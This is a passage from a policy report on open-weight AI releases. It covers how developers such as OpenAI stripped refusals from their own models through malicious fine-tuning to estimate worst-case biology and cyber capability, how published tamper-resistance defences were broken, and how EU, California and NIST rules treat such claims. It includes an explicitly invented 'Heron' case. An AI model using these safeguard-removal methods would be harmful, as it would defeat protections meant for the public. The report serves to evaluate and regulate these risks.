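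| Release | Claim that safeguards survive tampering | Tampering test reported | Tester | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | None: OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove refusals | Yes, retraining for maximum biology and cyber capability | OpenAI, with some biology tests run jointly with SecureBio | "Contributed" to the decision to release |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | None: the company calls refusal safeguards shallow | Yes, fine-tuning for worst-case capability | Thinking Machines | One of three kinds of evidence that release would add little risk |
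| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Not established | Not established | UK and US government institutes tested cyber capability | Not established |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Not established; Meta describes ordinary refusal training | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August 2026) | None found; Z.AI said that it had added safeguards against malicious requests | None found | Vetted security partners evaluated the model | Z.AI held back the weights during two weeks of safety evaluation |

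The comparison does not cover Google's Gemma 4 or Mistral Large 4. Casper and colleagues examined the earlier Gemma 3 and found a few sentences on data curation and nothing on tampering.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The gpt-oss test is much better documented than the other. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the one TAR's developers had in mind.

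They first trained the model not to refuse requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. This did not surprise them, because people had already published similar "uncensored" versions of many other open models.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser. One test consisted of open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had looked only at the released version's score, its case for release would have depended entirely on the refusals.

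OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

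The researchers also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, but on three of the tests at least one of the others came close. On the fourth, a new set of troubleshooting questions, both the retrained gpt-oss and the version without the extra training did clearly better than the other three models.

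SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues state in their abstract that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which is true of OpenAI's own biology tests but not clearly true of SecureBio's. OpenAI would still rate a model level with o3 as below High, but an attacker would need to improve less on OpenAI's retraining to reach High.

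The extra training hardly improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on a harder, professional set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach, which the hacking practice did not fix. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the model's score, and none added more than four percentage points.

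Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They also say they were not making a final judgement of the risk, and that OpenAI bases that judgement on other considerations too.

### A case for release that assumes the safeguard is gone

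OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss did not depend on the model's refusals being hard to remove, because OpenAI's researchers had already removed them. It also did not depend on the filtering of biology data having worked, and the researchers found no clear sign that it had. OpenAI made no claim about durability, so a retest like the one that broke TAR could not undermine this case for release.

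What OpenAI needed instead was a good estimate of how dangerous the model could become. Let $M$ be the highest score that the testers reached with any attack, $M^*$ the highest score that any attacker could ever reach, and $T$ the score at which the developer would refuse to release the model. Testers can only find attacks that exist, so

$$M \le M^*$$

The developer wants to know that $M^*$ is below $T$, but the test shows only that $M$ is. Simulated tampering gives a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, because an attacker can repeat the testers' best result and may beat it, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds". A worst-case study therefore has the same basic weakness as a first-party test of a defence, because later attackers may be more skilled or more persistent than the testers.

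But the error is probably smaller in a worst-case study. Removing a safeguard that hides an ability the model already has can change the result abruptly, as when the biological threat score rose from zero to above the expert baseline. Once the refusals are gone, a better attacker has to find further ability or teach the model something new, which is usually harder. OpenAI also used its most effective internal training methods, and few attackers could match its staff or computers.

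Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have set $M$ too low. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. A better search tool invented years later could therefore make the model more dangerous without anyone changing its weights.

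The attackers in this study also worked for the company that wanted to publish the model. OpenAI withheld the retrained versions because they might be dangerous, so outsiders cannot examine how thorough the attack was. They could repeat the work on the public weights, but most academic groups could not afford a similar budget.

The researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They then compared it with rival open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which they had not retrained. This probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, which worked against OpenAI's interest.

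The comparison with other open models has a different drawback. It treats whatever is already public as acceptable. Suppose that each new model scores three points above the best open model before it. No single release looks alarming, but ten raise the best open score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at absolute risk, which is why the comparison with o3 matters. But the release of stronger open models also limits the harm if the estimate for gpt-oss was too low, because attackers then have less reason to use gpt-oss.

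### How much Thinking Machines relied on Inkling's safeguards

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Inkling's full weights were available. Thinking Machines explained its decision to release them on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which says the company mainly considered whether Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to do so.

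Thinking Machines had three kinds of evidence. In its own tests of dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, both models performed much like other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tested for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI for how the model treats vulnerable users. Finally, Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst capabilities, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. The outside testing makes the overall assessment more credible, but the company ran the fine-tuning study itself, and that study is the most relevant to releasing weights.

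Thinking Machines relied little on refusals in this case. It calls refusal safeguards shallow, which is correct, and describes several ways researchers have got around them. It probably had less commercial reason than most developers to claim otherwise, since it focuses on customisation and sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, and would gain little by advertising a model that resists fine-tuning.

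Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling might make harmful capabilities easier to *use*, because it handles images and audio and is easy to customise. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the things their scores did not capture. A model that scored the same as its rivals could still be more useful to an attacker if it were cheaper or simpler to adapt.

Thinking Machines hopes that developers will eventually be able to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, for example by filtering the training data. It calls this an open research question and gives two reasons why it might fail. A capable model might work out the missing material by general reasoning, and the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too unclear to separate them. The company thinks the early evidence justifies more research, but its stated case for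 releasing Inkling doesn't depend on this separation being possible. Rosati and colleagues' October 2026 challenge to filtering therefore doesn't affect that case.

A bigger weakness is that Thinking Machines relied mainly on comparisons with other open models, so its conclusion is reassuring only to the extent that those earlier releases were safe. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models too, but also with o3, which it had placed below a fixed danger level. Thinking Machines accepts that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from limited access to open weights, or how uncertainty should affect the decision.

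### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer

The Chinese developer Z.AI came closest to making safeguards part of the case for publishing weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, which it had specifically trained the model to do. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls and gave selected security partners access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.AI had introduced safeguards to reject malicious requests while supporting legitimate defensive testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights after the two weeks.

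If Z.AI considered publication acceptable because the model had stronger refusals, it relied on a kind of safeguard that a little fine-tuning usually removes. Once the weights were public, Z.AI could also no longer reserve the most sensitive hacking features for trusted partners, unless the public weights lacked those abilities.

But a delay can be useful even if every safeguard fails afterwards, because it gives people time to repair vulnerable software. With the announcement, Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which suggests that it had this benefit in mind. Two weeks is a short time to fix so many, though some repairs may have started earlier. Z.AI's public statements don't show how much each reason mattered, and there is no sign that it claimed the safeguards would survive tampering.

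Z.AI has since developed a stricter standard with Concordia AI. In that framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights. They also present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice but report no such test of that model, though Z.AI may have run one without publishing it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Wagner is not independent, because his organisation works with Z.AI, but the delay is still a change from the 2025 releases, for which Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment.

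The public evidence on Kimi K3 concerns what the model could do before anyone tampered with it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

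Forkast, a trade publication, gives more of the results. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that required running code of its choice on a target system, whereas most of the cyber-capable US models completed about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Tampering could therefore remove little protection in this area, and the model's limited skill was more reassuring than its refusals. Moonshot then published the weights and a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The planned release date was already public when the two institutes reported, and it is unclear whether their findings affected the decision.

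Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone modify it (Hugging Face, 2026). Meta's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes standard training to refuse harmful requests and an assessment of chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The value of that assessment depends on whether Meta tested the model only as released or also after trying to remove its refusals and retrain it. These two kinds of test can give very different results, as the two versions of gpt-oss show.

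### No documented release has rested on a reversed claim

Nobody has shown that any of these five releases, or any of the ten in the survey by Casper and colleagues, depended on a tamper-resistance claim that outsiders later refuted. RepNoise and TAR failed as defences on small research models, and there is no public record of a major developer releasing weights because it trusted either one. On present evidence, false assurance of this kind is a possible future harm. That evidence is limited because developers publish only part of their reasoning and some of these releases are poorly documented.

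Releasing a model without any tampering test is a separate and probably more common problem. A developer that does this doesn't know what its model can do once someone has removed the refusals, even if it believes nothing false about durability. It needs to attack its own model to find out, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. More retests of published defences would not help, since the model may have no defence to retest.

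The danger may arise soon. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss works only while the model remains below the level OpenAI considers dangerous, even after someone strips its safeguards and retrains it. Above that level, a developer who still wants to publish the weights has to argue either that the benefits justify the risk or that some safeguard will hold. Wallace and colleagues expect even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues. They say continuing to release models safely will probably require new approaches, such as methods that stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

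Wallace and colleagues' examples of such methods include TAR and Booster. Qi and colleagues had broken TAR eight months earlier, and Wallace and colleagues cite that retest elsewhere in the same paper as evidence of how easily attackers disable refusals. Nobody had yet published the retests in which Booster failed. Wallace and colleagues were pointing to a line of research and did not adopt either defence, but their examples show where a developer might look once its model is too capable for the gpt-oss argument. Cybersecurity may be the first area where this happens, since Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to hold back for two weeks and then published the weights.

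## Could a fragile claim satisfy a regulator?

Nobody has shown that a major developer justified releasing a model by citing a safeguard that others later broke, but the law could give developers a reason to do so. Few safeguards still apply after a model is downloaded, and a peer-reviewed defence against tampering appears to be one of them. A developer who must explain why releasing a capable model is safe could therefore cite such a defence. Whether a fragile one would be enough depends largely on whether the law requires developers to describe their safeguards, follow a procedure or achieve an outcome.

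### Disclosure, process and result

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or file certain information. A process rule requires the developer to take certain steps, such as testing the model before release. A result rule requires the developer to achieve a certain outcome, such as keeping the risk below a limit, but lets the developer choose how. Most laws combine these types of rule.

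Suppose a developer builds a published defence into its model, and nobody yet knows that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would defeat it. The developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by describing the defence accurately, even if this means disclosing that only its inventors have tested it. It can satisfy a process rule by running the required tests, which the defence will pass if the attacks are weak. Under a result rule, the developer is in breach from the day of release, but the regulator has no reason to think so because all the available evidence suggests that the defence works.

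A result rule therefore doesn't prevent false assurance by itself, since someone still has to judge the evidence before release. But if the defence fails, the regulator can hold the developer responsible, whereas a developer who met a disclosure or process rule has complied even though the safeguard is worthless. The risk of being held responsible gives the developer a reason to examine the safeguard more carefully before release.

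### The European Union: a process with a result attached

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model carries such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning.

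The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces with a statement by the drafters, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks as one example. Signatories must also take into account how they plan to release the model.

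No number defines "sufficiently". Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, explains which are acceptable, and may release a model only after deciding that the model's risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for people disabling the safeguards and for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The inventors of RepNoise and TAR both overestimated their defences, so a developer who relies on a similar first-party result should arguably leave a wide margin. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could read "similar assessments" more narrowly, as covering only companies' own past risk assessments.

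The Code's requirements for evidence are fairly demanding. Developers must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case depends on it, and the testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the attackers the developer has in mind. The Code suggests repeating an evaluation under varied conditions as one sign that it is sound. The RepNoise team's original test would have done badly on that point because it gave the same score on every run.

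The glossary requires evaluations to be reproducible, but a developer may show this by "successful peer reviews and/or reproductions by independent third parties". Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that peer review alone is enough. Peer reviewers normally read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so they could not have found the fault in TAR's shuffling software. The developer would still have to meet the other requirements.

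The Code also relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research. This standard is relative, and TAR arguably met it in August 2024. But the requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable is not relative, so even the best available defence may be too weak to justify a release.

Both the developer's staff and independent outsiders must evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for outside evaluators and failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then treat the lack of outside evaluation as extra uncertainty.

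Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the model developer for money, operations or management. A university team that invented a defence could meet this condition while testing its own defence in the developer's model, but that would still be a first-party test. The Code's definition of independence also mentions suitable conflict-of-interest policies, which would give the AI Office grounds to object.

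If the evidence later proves unsound, the developer must update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the release to the AI Office. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Tse and colleagues, EU rules also treat anyone whose modifications significantly change a model's capabilities or systemic risk as its new provider. This could make an honest company responsible for the changes it makes to a model, but it will do little about someone who removes a safeguard in order to break the law.

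### California: a description with few conditions

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

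These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law would allow a developer to report that it used no outside evaluators.

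SB 53 clearly applies to open-weight releases, because it defines deployment to include giving a model to others for modification or copying. But it doesn't require any safeguard to survive modification. The developer must describe its approach to reducing risk in a framework, and the law largely lets the developer decide what that approach is. SB 53 is partly a process rule, because the developer must then follow the framework it wrote. A developer that promises independent retests must carry them out, but it could instead promise only to "consider current research" and have much less to do.

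*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier California proposals that included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to a result rule. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, including harms from modified copies of their models. A developer might still have cited a peer-reviewed paper on a fragile defence as evidence of its care. But it would have had to defend its decision to rely on the paper, which is harder than describing the paper accurately.

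New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 need the same close reading. A duty to publish a safety plan and a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model might both be called "frontier safety", but if a tamper-resistance defence were later shown to fail, the consequences would be very different under each.

### NIST: a warning without a penalty

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written voluntary guidance on misuse, known as AI 800-1. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared in January 2025, and NIST invited comments until 15 March. The draft cites an executive order as part of its basis, but President Trump revoked that order later in January.

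The draft sets out seven objectives, including measuring misuse risk and reducing it before deployment, and lets organisations meet them however they consider appropriate. It describes safeguards as "often brittle" and says that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. It also says that developers may be unable to replicate an attacker's time, resources or expertise, and that following the guidance cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

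The draft also covers models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks well, so a model can still be covered even if the released version refuses those tasks. According to another passage from the guidance, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, sharing weights can significantly limit monitoring for misuse.

Official guidance can encourage interest in durable safeguards before anyone knows how to build them. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 NIST document as an example of policymakers beginning to suggest such safeguards to manage the risks of open-weight models. A company could truthfully write that it had "followed NIST guidance" and adopted a published defence without showing that the defence works.

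The table applies the same questions to all three sets of rules.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must safeguards withstand modification? | Yes, "sufficiently", under the Code | No | No binding requirement |
| What evidence is enough? | Rigorous tests, including fine-tuning attacks; peer review can support a claim of reproducibility | A summary of the developer's own assessments and their results | Whatever the organisation considers appropriate |
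| Who must test? | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent outsiders | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Nobody has to; the draft encourages outside evaluation |
| What if someone overturns the evidence after release? | The developer updates its report and may have to withdraw the model | No express duty to correct the report on an unchanged model | No legal penalty |
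| Main kind of rule | Process, with a required result | Disclosure | Voluntary process |

### A filing that lasts four months

An invented case shows how these rules might work in practice. A company with yearly revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron using $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so both the EU and California rules apply. It has signed the EU Code. Heron knows enough hazardous biology that the company would not publish the weights without a safeguard. It therefore adds Lockstep, a defence from a peer-reviewed paper by a university team, and publishes the weights on 1 February 2027. Its documents for both regulators include this passage:

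> Heron includes Lockstep, a peer-reviewed defence against tampering. Its inventors found that 5,000 steps of fine-tuning did not restore hazardous biological knowledge. We ran ten similar attacks on Heron with the same result. We therefore consider the remaining risk acceptable.

On 1 June, another team reports that 400 steps restore most of the knowledge in the inventors' small research model. The four-month interval matches the one between the TAR paper and its retest. Nobody has tried the new attack on Heron yet.

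#### Under the EU Code

The passage alone would not be enough. Because the company's whole case depends on Lockstep, the Code requires the company to test Lockstep in depth. The company must also describe the defence's limitations, compare the risk Heron poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses when testers have drawn out its full capabilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It also needs outside evaluators unless an exception applies.

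Lockstep could still satisfy the AI Office. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. If the outside evaluators spend that time repeating the inventors' attacks, they may honestly report that the defence held. The Code requires up-to-date attack methods, so a more demanding AI Office could object that the testers hadn't tried to beat the defence. That objection would depend on its judgement of the testing's quality, since the Code sets no minimum number of attacks or training steps.

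The retest in June probably triggers a duty to update the Model Report. Signatories must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification has been "materially undermined", for example by new evidence that an assessment was materially inaccurate. The retest concerned a different model from the company's, but that is a weak reason not to update, because the company had relied on the inventors' result for that same small model.

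The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. Companies must separately update reports on their most capable models every six months, but this duty may not help because it doesn't apply if the model's capabilities and tendencies have stayed the same. The company could argue that Heron hasn't changed since February, even though people now know more about it.

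If the company now concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it can take down its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies. The Commission has had enforcement powers, including recalls, since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a recall order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

Heron's failure could also affect another release. Suppose that in April the company published Wren, a slightly less capable model with the same defence, and skipped outside evaluation because Wren was no riskier than Heron. If Heron loses its status as a safe point of comparison on 1 June, the company has until 1 December to find another comparison model or complete the assessment it skipped. People could keep downloading Wren for those six months unless the company or the Commission acted sooner.

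#### Under California's SB 53

The same passage would meet California's requirements for a transparency report much more easily. The company has to summarise its assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. It could report that no outside evaluator had tested Heron's resistance to fine-tuning and still comply with SB 53.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. In the passage, the company reports what the inventors found and what its own ten attacks did, and both reports remain true after June. A broader sentence, such as "attackers cannot restore this knowledge", would have been false from the start. But the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a peer-reviewed paper supported by ten internal tests would probably help the company claim the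 exemption. A prosecutor could answer that the earlier reversals were well known and that a reasonable company would have paid for a proper retest, and the law does not settle that dispute.

After 1 June, the company has no express duty to correct the report. It would need a new report if it released a new or substantially modified model, but Heron hasn't changed. The company would also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the retest isn't one, because the law's definition requires actual harm or certain deceptive behaviour by a model. The company must review its general framework at least once a year, but that doesn't necessarily mean reassessing Heron.

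The law is unclear on leaving the February passage online, because a court would have to decide whether the company was still making the statement. Repeating it in a new document would be riskier, because the company could hardly claim it acted reasonably if it knew about the retest and left it out. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million. One maximum penalty would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that makes $2 billion a year.

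Under California's framework requirement, a company that had promised to reassess any model when someone broke one of its safeguards would violate the law if it ignored a retest that broke one. This gives companies some reason to make vague promises, although customers and journalists can read the published framework and criticise it.

### How much could a regulator prevent?

Regulators don't have to accept what a company files. The AI Office can ask a signatory for detailed records of its tests and for more samples of the model's answers. The Commission can also demand information and access to the model, even if the company has followed the Code. An official who asked for the attack budget, the worst single run and the identity of the testers would quickly discover how little evidence there was for the claim about Lockstep.

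The Code also makes retests somewhat easier. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders can start testing an open-weight model on the day of release without asking for access.

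Timing limits what these powers can achieve, because neither the Code nor California's rules guarantee officials time to examine the evidence before the weights become public. The Code allows a company to deliver its Model Report on the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the company supplies an interim version that includes its justification. California also accepts a report that appears at the same time as the model. A review shortly after launch may be soon enough for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but thousands of people may have downloaded Heron's weights before an official opens the report.

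Officials also can't act on a retest they haven't heard about. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff and creating a team to track these developments. This may have improved since, but a regulator that relies on companies to report problems with their own safeguards will probably learn of them late.

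Regulators may not yet have accepted a defence that outsiders later broke. The retest of RepNoise and TAR showed that the two defences had failed, but it did not show that any official had relied on them. The rules are very new, and few developers have made public claims about tamper resistance that a regulator could have accepted. A case could also go unnoticed, because companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

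## How can a release decision avoid leaning on unverified robustness?

When a defence passes its tests, how much regulators and developers should believe the result depends mostly on how often a fragile defence would have passed the same tests.

### How much a passed test should count

Suppose that 10% of proposed defences are truly durable. Their builders test all of them, and 95% of the durable ones pass. So do 70% of the fragile ones, because the builders mostly try attacks they have already prepared for. Out of 1,000 defences, 95 durable and 630 fragile ones pass. The chance that a defence is durable, given that it passed, is

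$$\frac{95}{95 + 630} = 0.13$$

or 13%, hardly more than before the test. Now suppose that independent testers design attacks around each defence, and only 10% of the fragile ones survive. Then 95 durable and 90 fragile defences pass, and the chance rises to 51%.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 10% starting point. If testers had chosen defences at random, the fifteen failures counted earlier would be compatible with as many as 18% of defences being sound. Starting from 18%, a pass in the independent test would give a 68% probability that the defence is sound.

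More tests help only if their errors are unrelated. A defence that passes two such tests has a 91% chance of being durable. If the second team repeats the first team's attacks, the chance stays near 51%.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 40 units. It also does harm worth 10 units if the safeguard holds and 100 if it fails. If $p$ is the chance that it holds, the expected value of release is

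$$40 - 10p - 100(1 - p) = 90p - 60$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Neither test is enough on its own. Release would lose about 48 units on average after a pass in the builders' own test, and about 14 after a pass in the independent test. A single test could justify release only if it caught about 95% of fragile defences.

A careful developer might want more than 67%, because it cannot reverse publication but can still publish next year if it waits.

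Now suppose the harm without the safeguard is only 30. Release gains at least 10 units even if the safeguard is certain to fail, so the claim about durability doesn't affect the decision and nobody needs to test it. Harm here means the harm that release adds to what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by this marginal risk. If a model without its safeguard is no more dangerous than several already in circulation, its harm might therefore count as 30 rather than 100.

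### Assume that the safeguard is gone

This suggests that developers should assess a model for release as if someone had already removed its safeguards. They should credit a safeguard only for the delay or cost to attackers that independent testers have verified.

A defence that delays attackers can be valuable. Suppose the harm of 100 would build up evenly over ten months, after which better protection elsewhere would stop it. Each verified month of delay then removes 10 units of harm, and the release becomes worthwhile once the delay exceeds six months. No known defence comes close to that, since outside tests support resistance to several hundred training steps, which may take only minutes.

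The cost of removing a model's safeguards protects less than it seems to, because only one attacker has to pay it. If a team spends $40,000 removing them and 5,000 people download the result, the cost is $8 per person. A verified cost is therefore useful mainly when it is too high for anyone who would want to share the modified model.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 comes close to this rule. It sets risk thresholds by jointly considering where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the damage. For an open-weight model, "what it can do" means what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. Only green-zone models, whose risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, qualify for full release. Developers restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone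 models.

Tse and colleagues also ask developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. A developer who looks only at the released version's scores would therefore underestimate the danger of the model without safeguards by more when the model is larger.

An unverified claim could still influence a release decision under this framework. The framework recommends reducing a model's risk until it becomes acceptable, so a developer could add a published defence to a yellow-zone model and argue that it has moved to green. Tse and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain and say that developers should reflect this when they report and use them. But they leave developers to combine the four factors by "holistic judgment" and set no minimum for how long a safeguard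 must hold, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones.

### Using a staged release to gain time

When a decision does depend on a safeguard, the developer can stage the release, widening access step by step and looking for failures while it still controls the weights. Thinking Machines suggests monitored access over the internet, fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, and access for vetted defenders. Tse and colleagues add downloads for approved users only.

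Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages because developers can then watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. But developers learn little about tamper resistance from ordinary access over the internet, because customers cannot alter the weights. To test a defence, at least one outside team needs the weights and a clear instruction to break the defence. Every extra copy of the weights could leak, so the developer might let the team work on machines the developer controls.

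A developer could also put the same defence into a small, harmless model and publish that first. If someone breaks it, the developer learns of the weakness before releasing the large model. If nobody does, that is weaker evidence about the large model, and people may not have tried.

The retest of RepNoise appeared seven months after the original paper, and the retest of TAR four months after. No developer had hired a team to begin immediately, so commissioned testers could probably finish sooner. The two weeks that Z.AI took for GLM-5.3 might be long enough to run a standard set of attacks, but are probably too short to study an unfamiliar defence and design an attack around it.

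The developer should write down in advance which results would stop the release. Once it has announced a launch date, it will be tempted to explain a bad result away.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a four-month delay from staging a release matters to a company that competes by being nearly as good as the closed models. Thinking Machines points out that defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse the model. It wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful. It also notes that a model held back today may become safer to release as the world changes.

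### What a usable claim reports

A claim that supports a release decision has to show how much delay or cost the safeguard adds. Suppose that an independent team tests Lockstep, the invented defence from the previous section, in the invented Heron model. A useful report might begin like this:

> We assumed an attacker who has the weights, understands Lockstep and can use any published method of changing a model. We tried twelve kinds of attack, five of them designed around Lockstep, and ran each ten times at every budget. The table shows the most successful run. The safeguard is due for retesting by 1 December 2027, or sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack.

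| Attack budget | Cost and time | Biology score with Lockstep | Biology score without Lockstep | General knowledge with Lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 26% | 71% | 66% |
| 100 steps | $400, 2 hours | 30% | 71% | 65% |
| 1,000 steps | $4,000, 20 hours | 44% | 72% | 64% |
| 10,000 steps | $40,000, 8 days | 69% | 72% | 63% |

The defence works at first, since the model with Lockstep scores far lower than the undefended one after 1,000 training steps. But eight days of training recover almost all of the lost capability, and the model keeps nearly all its general knowledge. The developer can count on Lockstep to add at most eight days and $40,000 to an attack.

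If the testers had stopped at 100 steps, they would have reported that the defence held. This is why Zloczower and colleagues want evaluators to follow a defence as the attack continues. They also caution that, in their own curves, the early part of a long attack doesn't show how little training an attacker would need if they planned a short one. Each row of the table therefore needs its own attacks.

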